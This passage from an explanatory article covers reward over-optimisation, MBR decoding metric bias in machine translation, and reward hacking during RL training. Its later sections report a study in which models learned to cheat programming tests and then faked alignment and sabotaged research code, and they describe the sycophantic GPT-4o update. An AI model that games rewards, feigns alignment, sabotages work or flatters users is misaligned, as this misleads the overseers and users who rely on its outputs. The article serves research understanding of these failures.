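|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
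| 16 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With few samples, D rarely appears, and the result improves because the scorer ranks the other translations well. With 256 samples, the batch contains D 92% of the time, and D is selected whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would eventually produce D every time. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress in both cases.

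### Measuring the decline

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

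If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-N
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them. For best-of-N with α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and fall back to its starting level at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

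Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model than best-of-N did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward. These experiments therefore give no general reason to think either approach is safer with a flawed reward.

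Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the true reward's variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds 0.75 points of true reward on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a few bad outputs that score higher than all the good ones, like translation D.

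### Newer measurements

Preference training without a separate reward model has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. It found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for response length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

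Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can push a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. Their answer is that the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula comes from a simple model in which each response has a normally distributed true reward. The best of m responses then exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, so they limit the gain however much the developer optimises. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand would raise the limit by only about 40%.

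Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the N at which best-of-N reached its highest gold reward. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, this N followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so it is more certain that the best N grows slowly than that it follows the predicted curve exactly. They did not test human preferences or train a language model with reinforcement learning, and they could find the best N only because they had the gold model.

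### Metric bias in MBR decoding

Translation offers a better test of decoding because professional translators can mark the errors in each output. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each source text from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them by MBR decoding or reranking, using many different metrics. The table shows scores on automatic metrics, averaged over 14 language pairs, for greedy decoding and for MBR decoding that used the neural metric MetricX.

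| Judge | Greedy decoding | MBR decoding with MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| ChrF | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 |

The MetricX score improves most, as expected. Scores on two other neural metrics also clearly improve, and researchers have often accepted this kind of agreement as proof of a real gain. But scores on the overlap metrics, ChrF and BLEU, fall sharply, a more extreme version of the trade-off between COMET and BLEU that Ramos and colleagues found.

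Professional raters then marked errors in translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single neural metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. In some cases, such as MBR decoding with MetricX from Chinese to English, it was significantly worse. Evaluating with a different neural metric had therefore not removed the bias.

In one example, the Chinese source describes a customer calling to ask whether an order has been sent, then continues, "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The human rater counted this as a serious error, but XCOMET-XXL gave the translation a perfect 1.000. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the greedy translation.

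Kovacs and colleagues found that a mixture of metrics worked better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. Their best mixture, which included both neural and overlap metrics, made significantly fewer or less serious errors than greedy decoding overall, and it was the best system on five of the six language pairs. The mixture probably worked better because different metrics make different mistakes, so a bad translation that one overrates usually ranks lower on others.

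These results conflict with earlier work by Freitag and colleagues, in which human raters preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older models had more room to improve in fluency. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the human references on all six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric could improve fluency and style only slightly, but often made translations less accurate. The study used one language model and one rater per translation, so the balance between fluency and accuracy could differ with other models or raters.

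### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses "metric interference" to mean building a system with one metric and evaluating it with the same metric or a related one. The paper compares the effects of metric interference in data filtering and MBR decoding.

Filtering training data caused less trouble. When neural metrics were used to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, each metric's scores favoured the model trained on the data it had selected, but most other metrics also showed improvements over random selection. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16.

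The metrics diverged more under MBR decoding. With COMET as the utility, English-to-Chinese COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38, but ChrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. For about a third of the sentences, COMET rose while ChrF fell. Even where ChrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points, which would normally indicate a clear improvement. COMET also overrated these translations relative to human scores. Using BLEURT as the utility also inflated COMET, but less. Language models used as judges had the same bias.

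Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction that makes evaluations fairer, though it does not improve the translations. To correct COMET scores, for example, they train a small model to predict them from other metrics, using systems that were not built with COMET. The predicted score then replaces the inflated score of a system that was built with COMET. On data from a 2024 translation competition, this method ranked translations and systems more accurately than existing metrics did for most language pairs.

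The organisers of the 2025 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They had added language models as judges to reduce this bias, but some competitors had already used the same judging method as a reward.

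Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in the automatic rankings for Egyptian Arabic, Czech and Estonian, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Its training combined distillation from several large models with reinforcement learning (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In the human evaluation, which covered half of the competition's language pairs, Gemini 2.5 had the most wins, followed by GPT-4.1 (Dranch, 2025, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*). This fits the organisers' warning, although a count of wins across languages does not measure how much the metrics overrated any one system.

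### When training exploits the reward

Pombal and colleagues expected metrics to distort results less when used in training than when used to choose the output directly. This was true for data filtering, but two experiments from 2026 show that reinforcement learning can distort results much more.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, needed a reward that works without references to improve translation into languages with few human translations. They used a version of MetricX that accepts a source sentence and a translation, with or without a reference. After they trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with GRPO, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, because MetricX scores barely depend on which language a translation is in. In a test with a much smaller model, every output contained the translation twice. MetricX used the second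 copy as a reference and gave the first a high score for matching it.

To repair the reward, Liu and colleagues added two checks. A program identifies the language of the output and gives it the minimum reward, −25, if the language is wrong. Otherwise the reward is

MetricX score + 20 × F

where F measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. If P is the share of words in the translation that have a match in the source, and R the share of source words that have a match in the translation, F is 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a source sentence has ten words. A ten-word translation with eight matches gets an F of 0.8. If it adds ten words of invented text, P falls to 0.4 and F to about 0.53.

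| | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67 | 83 |
| MetricX reward | 92.43 | 40 |
| With language check | 3.96 | 79 |
| With language and word checks | 4.44 | 65 |
| Human references | 0 | 62 |

The language check solved the most obvious problem but left the translations too long, and the word check corrected most of the excess length. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human raters preferred the repaired model in 42% of comparisons and the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the repaired model in 51% and the original in 10%.

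The repair needed careful tuning. Raising the weight on the word check from 0 to 20 increased the average BLEU score on development data from 12.88 to 19.71, but raising it to 25 lowered the score to 16.66. Each added term also has its own weaknesses. For example, the word check gives high scores to words copied from the source, so the language check must also detect mixed-language text.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure in *GRRM* when they used several rewards to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to translate. The reward models had learned from Chinese–English data, but the language model trained on ten languages. The table shows another language model's judgments of translation quality.

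| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Language model that scores one translation at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Language model that compares the whole group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The models trained with the second and third rewards often answered in English when asked for another language. Someone who tested only translation into English would have concluded that all the rewards worked well.

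Yang and colleagues propose the last reward as a repair. Their scorer is given all the translations in a GRPO group together, writes a comparison and then ranks them. This makes an error easier to detect, because the scorer can compare the translation with one that doesn't have the error. But the ranking is only relative, so if every translation in the group is bad, training still reinforces the best of them.

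Decoding can exploit the same flaws. If each output of the original LLaMAX3 had a 7.67% chance of being in the wrong language, 92% of batches of 32 would contain at least one such output that a flawed scorer could select. The double translation is probably much rarer in ordinary samples. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick like this common after finding it once, while best-of-N has to find it again for every query.

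### Remedies

Combining several measures is the most broadly useful remedy, since it helped both MBR decoding (Kovacs and colleagues) and reinforcement learning (Liu and colleagues). In the running example, a second scorer that gives D only 0.1 would lower D's average score to about 0.53. If the second scorer rates the other translations correctly, C wins whenever C is in the batch. But the scorers must make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that found, according to its subtitle, that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

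The simplest remedy with best-of-N is to use a smaller N. In the running example, true utility peaks at about 0.63 with 14 or 15 samples. A developer can't calculate the best N without knowing the true utility, but can ask people to rate outputs at a few values of N and choose the one with the highest ratings.

**KL penalties.** A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model, but it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the running example, the reweighted optimum has a true utility of 0.54 when the penalty strength β is 0.2. When β is 0.05, the true utility falls to 0.25 because D's probability rises to 69%. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. The training run that produced 92% of its outputs in the wrong language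 also had a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.01.

**Pessimistic selection.** A decoder can also give less weight to very high scores. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to its score, whereas the optimum for a KL penalty uses an exponential factor. In the running example, the simplest form of the method gives D a probability of 3%. But A, the worst of the honest translations, still has a 34% probability, and the true utility is only 0.45.

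Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between these rules separately for each prompt. Their method samples candidates, scales the scores to between 0 and 1, and estimates how many lie near the top. It assumes that the share of outputs within a distance u of the highest possible score is about

u^(1/κ)

and estimates κ from the sample. With κ at 0.25, only 0.01% of outputs come within 0.1 of the top. With κ at 4, 56% do.

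The method strongly favours high scores when they are rare, because a cautious rule would almost never return one. It becomes more cautious when high scores are common, because an aggressive rule would pick the most extreme of them, where the scorer is least reliable. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, Hsu and colleagues found that adapting in this way improved on fixed rules with a range of language and reward models. However, the method uses only the scores, so it can be used to estimate when a high score is risky in general, but not whether a particular translation deserves its score.

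### What remains when a fix is removed

A developer who discovers that a decoding rule is harmful can switch it off before the next query. Because the weights have not changed, the system immediately returns to its earlier behaviour, including the fault that the rule was meant to correct. If a translation service drops its minimum length, for example, the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found are again the most likely outputs. Because a decoding-time fix hides a tendency without removing it, anyone who runs the same weights without the fix will see it again.

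Training can remove a model's misaligned tendency, but a mistake in the reward also becomes part of the model. Changing the prompt or the decoder may hide the resulting behavior, but removing it takes further training or a return to earlier weights. Errors in a decoding metric can also end up in the weights. If a developer fine-tunes a model on MBR translations, as Finkelstein and colleagues did, the model may learn the metric's bias and keep it after the developer stops using MBR decoding.

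Bad behaviour learned from a faulty reward can also spread to tasks where nobody used that reward. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way the tests counted as success.

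The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of behaviour. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people in invented scenarios, and tried to sabotage research code. Training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. An error in the measure of utility therefore led to misalignment in the AI safety sense.

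In one remedy, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Their explanation is that a model normally associates cheating with other bad conduct, and permission weakens the association. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary training.

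### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but had to undo it because a training mistake had made the model sycophantic. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged harmful impulses.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the same update may have contributed.

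OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and the users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the new version.

The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This decoding-time fix quickly reduced much of the problem, but the weights still made the model prone to flattery. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

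OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it still had the earlier weights and users had noticed the fault within days. Going back also meant losing whatever the update had improved. If a fault were found only after several more rounds of training, restoring the weights from before it would undo those rounds too.
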